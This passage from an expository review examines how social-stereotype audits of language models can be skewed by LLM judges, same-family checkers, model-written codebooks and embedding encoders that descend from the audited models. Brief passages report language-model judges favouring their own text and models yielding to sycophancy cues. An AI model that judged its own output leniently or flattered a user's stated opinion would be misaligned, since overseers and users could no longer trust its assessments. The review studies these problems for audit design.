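|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Eloundou and colleagues concluded that judges from other model families did not agree with people substantially better than the in-house judge did. For gender, the in-house judge had the highest correlation with human ratings. The smallest Llama model did far worse, so an outside judge can easily be a poor one.

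The Hispanic column is an exception to the overall conclusion. Two Llama judges agreed with people much better than GPT-4o did. OpenAI's models may share a blind spot here, as the circularity argument would predict. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not an OpenAI model, had the same low correlation as GPT-4o. The sample was also small. With about 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6.

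The high correlation for gender also needs some caution, because the researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the whole range of the judge's ratings. In ordinary chats the harmful-stereotype rate was below 0.1%, so nearly all pairs would have ratings close to zero. Agreement on a sample with many clear cases is weaker evidence of how well the judge rates subtle ones.

An earlier version of the judge's instructions stated which response had gone to which group, and the judge labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same label after the researchers swapped the groups, which is a contradiction. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and having the judge match each response to the group it would stereotypically go to.

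Here the errors came from knowing the group, not from a shared source with the answers. This suggests that response-only clustering has a benefit as well as a drawback, because the social category cannot affect how an encoder codes a given word if the encoder never receives that category.

### Removing a judge's vote on its own answers

Some auditors forbid a model to judge its own answers. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested such a rule as a check on its main results. The study gave eight language models statements that contained stereotypes and required each model to choose an answer and explain it. Three of these models, Qwen Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, then judged by majority vote whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype.

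The explanation conflicted with the chosen answer in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. The rate was similar, at 33.4% of 7,255 responses, when each judge's vote on its own explanations was removed and a case was kept only if the other two judges agreed.

The check could not settle whether self-judging matters, though its result looks like evidence that it hardly does. Five of the eight audited models never judged anything, so the rule did not affect their responses. For the other three, the rule dropped 704 responses, nearly a quarter of their total. In these cases, the other two judges disagreed and the model had cast the deciding vote on its own explanation. Dropping the responses did not test whether those votes were right.

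The published figures imply that answer and explanation diverged in about 43% of the dropped cases, compared with 33.4% of the rest. This difference does not prove that the models judged themselves leniently or harshly, because cases that split the other two judges are probably harder to code. A human or another outside model would have had to decide those cases to separate the two explanations.

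Gan and colleagues also compared the three-judge majority with human labels on 80 responses they had chosen for their difficulty. The majority matched the human labels for 75.9% of the explanations, and for 91.3% of those on which all three judges agreed. Agreement among judges is therefore a useful sign of reliability, although all three could still make the same mistake.

### Does a checker from the same family miss more?

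A model may also check the answers of a different model from the same family. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had one model answer a question and a second model read the first's reasoning before giving the final answer. The questions contained misleading cues: a claim that most people chose a certain option (bandwagon), a claim that experts recommended it (authority), an irrelevant remark about it (distraction) or the user's opinion (sycophancy). They expected a checker from the same family to share the first model's blind spots.

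The table gives the percentage of correct answers on factual questions. Each figure comes from 200 questions, 50 in each of four subjects.

| First model and checker | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, no checker | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 7B, checked by Qwen 72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 72B, checked by GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
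| Qwen 72B, checked by GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 72B, checked by MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 72B, checked by DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 72B, checked by Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

The results with GPT-4o as the checker support using an outside model on bandwagon, authority and, by a small margin, distraction questions. But on bandwagon and authority questions, the same-family pair did better than four of the five pairs with an outside checker. Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 roughly halved accuracy on bandwagon questions compared with using no checker.

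Models that differed more did not always make better checkers either. Wang and colleagues measured how differently the models responded to a small set of test prompts. GPT-4o was about as similar to the Qwen models as models from the same family were to each other, yet it was the best checker on three of the four biases. Kimi-K2.5 differed most from all the other models and was the worst checker on two.

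The comparison between families is rough, because the experiment had only one same-family pair, and that pair started with a much smaller model than the others. Wang and colleagues also reported no confidence intervals, and the biases they studied concern how models respond to misleading cues, not how they describe social groups. Still, the results give a reason not to choose a coder only because it comes from a different model family.

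### Does a model code better with its own categories?

A model can also influence coding by inventing the categories. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models from five companies write codebooks (lists of categories with rules for applying them) for 668 workplace interviews. The researchers split the interviews into 13,166 short passages. Each model then coded all the passages three times with its own codebook and three times with a shared one written by Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

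They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models were not more consistent with their own categories, although they should have been if they had a special understanding of them. The difference in alpha between own and shared codebooks ranged from −0.024 to +0.018, and five of the seven models other than Opus were slightly more consistent with the shared one.

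An auditor who repeats own-model coding several times could also get stable results and still not know that another model would code many answers differently. Across repeated runs with its own codebook, each model reached an average alpha between 0.76 and 0.92, but when different models applied the shared codebook, the average was only about 0.69.

Related models agreed slightly more than unrelated ones, with average agreement of about 0.71 among the four Anthropic models and 0.68 among the four from other companies. Tamme and colleagues did not treat this as a company effect, partly because an Anthropic model had written the shared codebook. The gap is also small compared with the disagreement within each group.

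The codebooks differed more. The average number of categories ranged from 15 to 25 across models. For one set of interviews, Opus used five categories for workload, including one for working hours and another for protected time and recovery, while GPT-4.1 used three broader ones. As with "assertive" and "bossy", but on a larger scale, one model's categories can omit a distinction that another's include.

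The study is limited as evidence on circularity because the models coded what people had said, not the models' own answers, and no human coded the passages for comparison. Tamme and colleagues could therefore measure the codes' consistency but not their correctness, and they noted that their results do not rule out a preference for a model's own categories.

### Why a judge is an imperfect stand-in for an encoder

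The studies of judges mainly test the last premise, that replacing a related model with a separate one helps. They provide little evidence about whether a bias in word choice also affects which words a model's embeddings place close together, because judging and encoding are different tasks.

An auditor using a judge can explain in the instructions that "bossy" is a criticism, or hide the groups. If SBERT misplaces a word, the auditor cannot correct it by rewording the task, because SBERT takes no instructions.

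Language models used as judges can also fail in ways that encoders cannot. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models favoured their own text when judging quality. An encoder only assigns each text a position, which an algorithm later compares with others, and does not judge quality or authorship. Self-preference among judges is therefore weak evidence that a model's embeddings would miscode its answers.

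Conversely, a model that judges responses well may still have embeddings that represent them poorly. Companies train their chatbots not to give stereotyped answers, and a chatbot's verdict on a response is itself an answer. That training may teach a model to label "bossy" as a sexist criticism when asked, while its hidden states still place the word close to "assertive". GPT-4o's agreement with people on gender shows that a company's model can judge that company's chatbots well, but it does not show what an auditor would find by clustering the same responses with GPT-4o's hidden states.

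## How independent is a separate embedding model?

Nicolas and Caliskan called their coding independent because SBERT was not one of the models they audited. An encoder can differ from an audited model in three respects:

- Parameters: the two models consist of different numbers.
- Ancestry: they started from different base models and learned from different text.
- Learned structure: they place different texts close together.

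A separate embedding model has different parameters from the audited model, but the two may share ancestry, and even unrelated models may learn a similar structure. That structure determines the codes. If both models merge the same words, coding with the separate model produces the same errors as coding with the audited model.

### How language models get into encoders

SBERT started from BERT, a small model by today's standards. Many newer encoders start from the large models behind chatbots. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* includes a spring 2026 ranking of encoders on MTEB, a widely used set of benchmarks. The top six all came from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Gemini families of chatbot models. Some of the smaller encoders still in use also descend from language models.

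An embedding model is most directly tied to a language model when it is built from that model's weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, made the encoder E5-Mistral by adapting the open language model Mistral-7B with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. E5-Mistral is therefore mostly Mistral-7B. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding is similarly close to the language model Qwen3. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, started from Qwen3's weights, and the finished encoder returns the last layer's hidden state at the end of the text. An auditor who codes Qwen3's answers with this encoder is using the hidden states of a retrained Qwen3.

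An encoder can gain knowledge from its base model that its own training does not replace. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) compares a version of Google's encoder that started from the language model Gemma 3 with one that started from random weights. The average benchmark score was 60.4 with Gemma's weights and 45.2 without them, and the score on clustering tasks was 50.3 with them and 41.5 without.

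A language model can also write the encoder's training examples. Each example typically has a query $q$, a matching text $d^+$ and one or more texts $d^-$ that do not match. In simplified form, training reduces

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum e^{\cos(q,d^-)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant. The loss falls as the query moves towards its match and away from the other texts. For E5-Mistral, $\tau$ was 0.02. If the query has a cosine of 0.80 with its match and 0.78 with a single non-match, the fraction is about 0.73. Widening the gap to 0.10 raises it to about 0.99, so even small differences in similarity matter to the training.

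Training pulls the phrases "an assertive manager" and "a bossy manager" together if the examples present them as a match, and pushes them apart if the examples present one as a non-match for the other. When a language model writes the examples, its own associations can influence which phrases are presented as matches and which as non-matches.

Some of E5-Mistral's training data came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which first listed possible tasks, such as finding documents that answer a health question, and then wrote queries, matches and non-matches for them. The two models produced 500,000 examples, a quarter of them from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the full training set also included 13 public datasets. For Qwen3 Embedding, Qwen3-32B wrote about 150 million pairs of texts, and the researchers reused about 12 million of the best in a second stage of training. They gave the model a role to play for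 each document so that the queries would resemble those of different kinds of users. This adds variety, but the data also partly reflect how Qwen3 portrays different people.

An embedding model trained on human-written text can still learn a language model's judgements about which texts belong together. In *Gemini Embedding*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to remove poor examples from datasets that people had labelled and to choose hard negatives, which are texts that resemble a match but do not answer the query.

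Finally, an embedding model can inherit structure from a language model through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma to reproduce the vectors of Gemini Embedding, so some of EmbeddingGemma's structure comes directly from a model derived from Gemini.

### Which audits would these encoders compromise?

| Encoder | Base model | Other language models in its training | Audits affected |
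|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote examples | Mistral and OpenAI models |
| Qwen3 Embedding | Qwen3 | Qwen3-32B wrote examples | Qwen models |
| EmbeddingGemma | Gemma 3 | Gemini wrote examples; Gemini Embedding was the teacher | Gemma and Gemini models |
| Harrier 0.6B | Qwen3 | GPT-5 wrote examples; a Gemma-based encoder was the teacher | Qwen, OpenAI and Gemma models |

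The last encoder in the table, Microsoft's Harrier, shows that an encoder can be closely related to other companies' models. According to *Microsoft Open Sources Harrier Embeddings Family* (2026), the 0.6-billion-parameter version is built on Qwen3 and the largest on Gemma 3. Microsoft (2026) generated training text with GPT-5 and used the largest version to teach the smaller ones, so the 0.6-billion-parameter version has links to models from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) is also built on Qwen3 and learned from Qwen3 Embedding, so it would be a poor choice for an independent audit of Qwen3.

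A shared base model is the most serious link, because the encoder inherits weights that may already contain the associations under audit. Synthetic examples are a weaker link, since they pass on only what appears in the text, and most of them concern search queries rather than descriptions of social groups. Benchmark scores do not measure how much social bias the encoder picks up in either case, so the table shows only where independence is doubtful and does not report any known contamination of results.

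The taxonomy study would have had this problem with E5-Mistral, a more modern encoder that was already available. GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated part of the encoder's training data, and E5-Mistral's base model came from the company that made Mixtral, so this separate encoder would still have been linked to two of the three audited models.

### SBERT's older ancestry

SBERT was a better choice in this respect. The original version dates from 2019, before any of the audited models existed, so none of them could have generated its training examples or supplied its starting weights.

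The embedding model's training text was less separate. BERT learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Nicolas and Caliskan list Wikipedia and books among ChatGPT's sources too, along with Reddit and a large crawl of the web. Mixtral's developers say only that its data came from the open web, so nobody outside the company can measure the overlap. Stereotypes common in English writing could have entered all these models without any of them learning from another.

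Developers have also released many encoders under the name "SBERT", with different base models and training data, and the main text of the taxonomy preprint does not specify which one the researchers used. The encoder's origins are therefore somewhat uncertain, and a description of the 2019 original may not fit it exactly.

Choosing an old encoder for its independence can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not report a score for SBERT, but they did for SimCSE, which also combines BERT with labelled sentence pairs. SimCSE scored 33.4 on 11 clustering datasets, against 50.3 for E5-Mistral. The gap may be smaller in a stereotype audit, because these datasets mostly require grouping documents by topic rather than sorting words about people. Still, an auditor may have to choose between an encoder that makes more mistakes and one whose mistakes are more likely to match the audited model's.

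### Do separately trained models learn the same structure?

Models with no common ancestry may still represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued that models converge as they improve because they all learn from data about the same reality. To test this, they gave two models matching inputs, such as a picture and its caption, and measured how many of each item's nearest neighbours the models had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models. But the highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

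*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence about text encoders. It introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's without seeing any text that both have encoded. Training rewards translations that look like the second encoder's real vectors and that return to their starting point when translated back. For some pairs of encoders, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. This could hardly work if each encoder arranged texts in its own arbitrary way.

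However, several of those encoders were based on BERT, so their shared origin may explain part of the similarity. Even with a high average similarity, two encoders could agree closely on sports, medicine and law but differ on particular words, such as whether "bossy" belongs with "assertive".

Convergence is fine when both models are right, as a good encoder and a good language model should both place "friendly" near "sociable", but an auditor needs their errors to be independent. Suppose the audited model wrongly merges 10% of word pairs and a separate encoder also merges 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the encoder will repeat about a tenth of the audited model's errors. If both learned the same misleading patterns from the same kind of text, it could repeat all of them. The encoder is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it does little to separate the coding from the audited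 model's bias.

Some studies use encoders to measure how alike a model's descriptions of a group are. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, warn that these encoders may have biases similar to those of language models because both learn from comparable text. Instead of using an encoder, they showed models computer-generated faces and measured how predictable each next word was as the model wrote a short story about the person. In GPT-4 Turbo, the words were more predictable for Black people than for white people, and for women than for men. Llama 3.2 showed a similar pattern, but not all the models they tested did.

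This approach removes the encoder's bias from the measurement, but it cannot replace coding in an audit of stereotypes, because predictability measures how varied the descriptions are, not whether they concern morality, ability or health. The approach also requires access to the model's next-word probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

### Does similar geometry mean similar bias?

Two models that arrange texts similarly may still treat social groups differently. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared the biases of 30 language models from four families using more than a million prompts. For some open models, it also compared the hidden states of the base version with those of the chatbot made from it.

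They used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, this method makes a table of how similar the model's hidden states are for every pair of prompts. It then centres the tables to remove overall averages, treats each table as one long vector, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. A score of 1 means that the two models have the same pattern of similarities, even if their hidden states look different.

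The researchers measured behaviour with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions give too little information to answer. For example, a model might be told about a man and a woman and then asked which of them is bad at maths. The correct answer is "unknown", and choosing either person may reveal a stereotype. The table compares base and chatbot versions on the 2,836 gender questions of this kind. The bias score runs from −100 (against the stereotype) to 100 (stereotypical).

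| Model | CKA between base and chatbot | Answers that changed from a person to "unknown" | Bias score, base to chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.991 | 11.2% | 11.6 to 15.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.974 | 35.9% | −11.5 to −2.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.983 | 18.1% | 0.4 to 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.936 | 73.1% | 4.0 to −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.983 | 53.3% | 2.9 to 0.0 |

The hidden states of all five pairs were very similar, but the changes in behaviour ranged from small to very large. Gemma 7B and Gemma 3 12B had the same CKA, a measure of hidden-state similarity, to three decimal places, yet chatbot training changed about three times as many answers to "unknown" in Gemma 3 12B. Similar hidden states are therefore weak evidence of similar biased behaviour.

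Jeong and colleagues conclude that chatbot training mostly suppresses stereotypes without removing them from the model's representations. In a second test, the questions offered only two groups to choose from, and stereotyped choices reappeared in several chatbots, especially small ones. This supports the idea that "unknown" can hide a preference. But the CKA scores do not prove that the stereotypes survived intact. CKA summarises similarities across many prompts, so it could stay high even if training had changed how the model represents a few important words.

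This matters for encoders built from a language model, such as Qwen3 Embedding, which shares a base model with a Qwen3 chatbot. If chatbot training leaves most of the base model's internal similarities in place, the encoder may share them with the chatbot, even when the chatbot's answers have become more cautious. But the study did not include encoders, and their training changes similarities directly, so they may keep fewer of the base model's similarities.

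The study is less informative about unrelated models. In BBQ, chatbots from different companies often had similar results because they frequently answered "unknown". When they had to choose a group, LLaMA 2 leaned towards women and the Gemma 3 12B chatbot towards men. The researchers treat comparisons between companies as descriptive because the models differ in design, data and training all at once. They also could not examine the hidden states of closed models.

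The taxonomy study also found that models closely matched human participants in how often they mentioned each of the 14 dimensions (correlations of 0.94 to 0.96), but not in how positive their descriptions on each dimension were (0.11 to 0.27). These figures come from written answers, not embeddings, but they suggest that two models can divide up a subject in the same way and still differ on whom they describe favorably. Agreement on broad topics could also explain why Llama 3's own embeddings and SBERT's led to the same list of dimensions.

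### What open availability adds

Nicolas and Caliskan chose SBERT partly because it is openly available. One benefit is that an auditor can download an encoder's weights and keep a fixed version, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only online. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash during a study by Jeong and colleagues, who had to use a different Gemini model for one of their analyses. If an encoder were withdrawn in the same way, later researchers could not code new answers on the same scale.

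If the encoder's weights are open, other researchers can repeat the coding with the same software and settings and get nearly identical vectors. To make this possible, the published study must give the exact version of the encoder and describe how the text was prepared. Critics can also test the encoder on words they choose, for instance to see whether it distinguishes "assertive" from "bossy".

Open weights do not make an encoder independent. Llama 3's weights are also open, which made it possible to code Llama 3's answers with its own embeddings. Open weights may also come without the training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes open weights, which let researchers run and adapt a model, from fuller open source, which includes the training data and code. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that when developers disclose only part of their data, users cannot know what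 biases or preferences training introduced.

Anyone can download and use Qwen3 Embedding under a permissive licence, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much companies disclose about their models, placed its maker, Alibaba, in the bottom half. Meta, which makes Llama, was also in the bottom half. According to *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025), most of the best encoders come from companies that keep their data and training code closed.

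A label that says a model's training data are public can mislead when the model derives from another. In its survey of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) classified a derived model only by the data its developers added, not by the data used to train its base model. An encoder could therefore count as fully disclosed even if only the company behind its base model knows what that model was trained on. An auditor tracing an encoder's ancestry has to check each stage separately. BERT passes at the first stage because the survey lists its training data as disclosed and publicly available.

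Some developers have recently released more than model weights. *mDenseOn with the mLateOn* describes encoders published with their training scripts and datasets, including the data for both stages of training. An auditor who suspects that such an encoder wrongly treats two words as equivalent can search its training examples for the cause. An auditor who has only the weights can find the error but can't trace it to the training data.

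## Can the encoder's own biases change what an audit finds?

An encoder can be biased even if it has no connection to the audited model. SBERT learned from human writing, which contains stereotypes. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) mention the general criticism that bias audits of generated text may pick up biases from the outside models used for measurement. The problem is hard to avoid. Their own study compared six ways of detecting bias in the reasoning that models write before they answer, and it scored all six against the verdicts of another language model, Llama 3 70B.

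An encoder's bias distorts a comparison between groups if it causes differential coding error, meaning that the encoder miscodes responses about one group more often than equivalent responses about another.

### How coding errors create, shrink or hide a gap

Suppose 40% of a model's responses about each of two groups concern sociability. The encoder wrongly puts 10% of these responses for group A and 30% for group B in other clusters. The audit then reports 36% for group A and 28% for group B, a gap of 8 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal.

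Errors that are equally common for both groups do less harm. If the true figures are 50% and 30% and the encoder misses 20% of the sociability responses for each group, the audit reports 40% and 24%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the audit still correctly shows which group has more sociability content. Unequal errors can also hide a real gap completely, as the last row of the table shows.

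| True share, A and B | Share missed, A and B | Reported share, A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 10% and 30% | 36% and 28% | false gap |
| 50% and 30% | 20% and 20% | 40% and 24% | smaller gap |
| 50% and 30% | 40% and 0% | 30% and 30% | no visible gap |

An encoder can also make the opposite mistake and put unrelated responses in the sociability cluster. Let $p$ be the true share of sociability responses, $m$ the share of them that the encoder misses, and $f$ the share of all other responses that it wrongly includes. The reported share is

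$$p' = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

If the encoder's miss rate $m$ and false-positive rate $f$ are the same for both groups, the reported difference is $(1-m-f)(p_A-p_B)$, where $p_A-p_B$ is the true difference. Equal error rates therefore cannot create a gap, and they cannot reverse one unless $m$ and $f$ add up to more than 1. With $m$ at 20% and $f$ at 10%, a true gap of 20 percentage points is reported as 14.

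An auditor who knows the error rates can undo the distortion by solving for the true share:

$$p = \frac{p'-f}{1-m-f}.$$

In the first row of the table, where $f$ is 0, this gives 0.36/0.9 = 0.40 for group A and 0.28/0.7 = 0.40 for group B, so the false gap disappears. The correction needs separate error rates for each group, which the auditor can estimate by having people who don't know the groups code a sample. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 sociability responses per group, miss rates of 10% and 30% would be easy to tell apart, but rates of 10% and 15% would not.

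The encoder can make more mistakes for one group even when it receives only single words and never the group's name. Suppose a model calls group A "friendly" and "outgoing" but calls group B "friendly" and "hospitable". If the encoder places "hospitable" near words for hotels and restaurants, the audit will miss more of the sociability content for group B. This would happen even if the encoder had learned no stereotype about group B. An encoder with strong stereotypes about group B might still place all of these words correctly.

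Longer texts carry more risk of differential coding error because they can contain a person's name or pronoun. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates this error with 19 language models as coders. The researchers inserted first names into 211 short biographies, and the models annotated pairs of texts that differed only in the name, one typical of white Americans and one typical of a minority. Any systematic difference between the codes therefore had to come from the name, and the codes followed racial stereotypes.

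The effect may be smaller with ordinary names, because the researchers chose especially distinctive ones. They used an embedding model to select names whose vectors were close to one ethnic group's and far from the others'. This selection could work only because the embedding model had learned which names belong to which groups. An encoder given a sentence containing a name may therefore encode the person's likely ethnicity, even if the sentence never mentions it.

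### SBERT as the subject of an audit

In their study of direction and prevalence, Nicolas and Caliskan looked for stereotypes in SBERT itself. They used the all-mpnet-base-v2 version, whose training text included Reddit, Wikipedia and WikiAnswers. In SBERT's associations with Hispanic and Asian surnames, the order of the two groups on the prevalence of warmth was the opposite of ChatGPT's, although the difference between the groups in SBERT was not statistically significant.

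They also compared both models with people. A sample of 1,790 Americans listed four characteristics for each of several groups, and the researchers coded these answers with the same dictionaries. The table shows each model's correlation with the human scores across 506 matched observations.

| Score | ChatGPT | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, direction | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Competence, direction | 0.50 | 0.18 |
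| Warmth, prevalence | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Competence, prevalence | 0.50 | 0.22 |

SBERT came close to ChatGPT only on how often warmth came up. It was much worse at reflecting whether people see a group as warm or cold, competent or incompetent. The direction of warmth and competence in its associations explained 2.7% of the variation in how positively people said society views the groups, compared with 17.1% for ChatGPT.

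These results do not show that SBERT encodes more prejudice than ChatGPT. Low agreement with human stereotypes could mean that SBERT encodes different stereotypes, weaker ones, or associations that are not stereotypes. The words closest to "nurse" in an encoder may be other words about hospitals. ChatGPT, by contrast, was explicitly prompted for characteristics that Americans associate with the group.

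The surname results also rest on few words. Competence made up just 3% to 7% of the 50 words closest to each surname, so each competence direction score depends on roughly one to three words. SBERT's scores were 0.52 for Asian surnames, 0.44 for Hispanic ones and 0.06 for white ones, but with so few words, even this large gap is weak evidence of a bias against white people.

More importantly, this audit measured links between groups and traits, while the taxonomy study clustered short responses such as "friendly" without the groups they described. SBERT's associations with the surname Garcia cannot change the vector for "friendly" if Garcia is not in the text. Group associations could still affect responses that name a group, which were common enough to form one of the taxonomy's 14 dimensions, and perhaps words with a strong gender association, such as "motherly". For most of the taxonomy's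 responses, it matters more whether SBERT confuses one trait with another, which an audit of its group stereotypes does not test.

### When "she" and "he" change a similarity score

Researchers have found a clearer effect of encoder bias in automatic metrics, which score generated text by comparing it with a reference text written or approved by people. Older metrics count shared words or letter sequences, while newer ones such as BERTScore use a language model to compare meanings.

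*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022), which describes itself as the first systematic study of social bias in the newer metrics, tested whether changing only a person's identity changes the score. One reference sentence says that a carpenter made a desk for a clerk because the clerk needed one. The two outputs replace the second "clerk" with "she" or "he". The reference doesn't indicate the clerk's gender, so both should score the same, but BERTScore gave 70 to "she" and 39 to "he" on a scale from 0 to 100. In another example, about a manager who is more senior than an attendant, it gave 44 to "she" and 71 to "he".

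Across 396 such pairs, the average gap in scores was between 7 and 21 points for the five metrics that use language models and below 1.3 for the five older metrics. The newer metrics were also more biased on race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status, although the older ones had fairly large gaps on age and socioeconomic status. The researchers had to change more of the wording for those attributes, which lowers any score that depends on matching words.

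The averages leave out the direction of each gap. A metric that scored "she" higher for half the clerks and "he" higher for the other half would get a high bias score even if it had no consistent stereotype. The averages therefore measure how sensitive a metric is to identity words, and the evidence that this sensitivity follows stereotypes comes from the individual examples. For one sentence, the study traced the gap to how a metric called MoverScore matched words. It had matched "she" in the output to "nurse" in the reference, but "he" to "the".

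How a metric used its language model affected its bias more than which model it used. BLEURT, which further trains its model to predict human ratings, was the most biased of the newer metrics, and the researchers suspect that this extra training added bias. SBERT also starts from a language model and then learns from human labels, so an auditor should allow for the possibility that an encoder is more or less biased than the model it came from.

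BERTScore compares texts word by word, whereas SBERT compares one vector per text, so the size of the gaps in BERTScore does not carry over to SBERT. But the same kind of test works for any encoder. If "she is caring" and "he is caring" are assigned to different clusters, the pronoun has affected the coding.

### What is known about current encoders

In 2024, *Bias in Text Embedding Models* noted that few studies had systematically compared which embedding models were most biased and on which attributes. There is more evidence now, but most of it concerns search and hiring. *Map of Encoders* (2026), which compares encoders by how they represent sentences, cites earlier findings of social bias in both BERT-era encoders and newer ones built from large language models. It did not measure those biases but recommends doing so before adding any encoder to its map.

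Larger encoders do not seem to be reliably fairer. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) changed gendered wording in a hiring search and found little evidence that an encoder's number of parameters predicts how well it withstands such changes. The direction of the bias also varied by encoder and sometimes by the length of the text. Nomic Embed favoured masculine forms more strongly on longer texts, while PPLX Embed and one version of Arctic Embed changed little. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an encoder's results on single words will hold for paragraphs.

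*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) provides some evidence of where the bias arises inside an encoder. It examines search encoders, which often score documents about men higher than otherwise similar documents about women. It traces the gender signal to the input word vectors and then through a small set of attention heads, the components that let a model combine information from different words. The same heads also help match the words of a query with those of a document. This makes the bias difficult to remove, since changing these heads may also affect how well the encoder recognises related texts.

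If the signal starts in the input vectors, a single gendered word may be enough to trigger it, so responses such as "motherly" and "bossy" are worth checking even in an audit that never embeds the group's name. But Chen and colleagues studied search scores and did not test whether the signal would move such a word into a different cluster.

The bias measure also affects which encoder looks best. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) used 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. For each profession, it computed the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies, and treated a higher average as a sign of less gender bias. This average is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the encoder finds biographies of the same gender. Suppose encoder X averages 0.85 for mixed-gender pairs and 0.95 for same-gender pairs, while encoder Y averages 0.60 for both. Only X separates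 men from women, but its higher mixed-gender average would make it look less biased than Y. Men and women in the same profession may also write about different specialisms, in which case a lower similarity would be accurate.

None of these measurements compares how often an encoder miscodes descriptions of different groups, which is what an auditor of stereotypes most needs to know. They do show that bias persists in newer encoders.

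### Does the chatbot or the encoder make groups look alike?

The most developed example of a finding that might partly come from the encoder is homogeneity bias, the tendency to portray members of some groups as more alike than members of others. Psychologists have long studied this bias in people, who tend to see groups with less power and status as more uniform.

In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested ChatGPT for the same tendency. They asked GPT-3.5 to write stories, biographies and other texts of about 30 words on African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each of 104 prompts, encoded them and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of texts from the same prompt. A higher average similarity means the texts about a group are more alike.

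Measured with BERT vectors, texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about white Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men, but only by 0.04.

Their explanation was that ChatGPT had learned from text in which these groups appear less often or in more stereotyped ways. Some of their evidence did not depend on an encoder, and it clearly showed that ChatGPT wrote about these groups differently. In a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, two topics about hardship and adversity dominated 42% of the texts about African Americans, 26% for Asian Americans, 19% for Hispanic Americans and 4% for white Americans.

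Shared topics did not fully account for the result. Texts about the three minorities were still more alike than those about white Americans when the researchers asked for stories about a chef cooking for a loved one, and when they compared only texts about hardship. They suggested that similar meanings or sentence structures might explain the remaining difference, since encoders capture these but topic models do not.

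*Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4* (Lee and Lai, 2024) proposes another explanation for the similarity among ChatGPT's texts about minorities. An encoder trained on stereotyped text might place these texts close together regardless of their content, in which case the similarity would partly reflect the encoder's bias rather than ChatGPT's.

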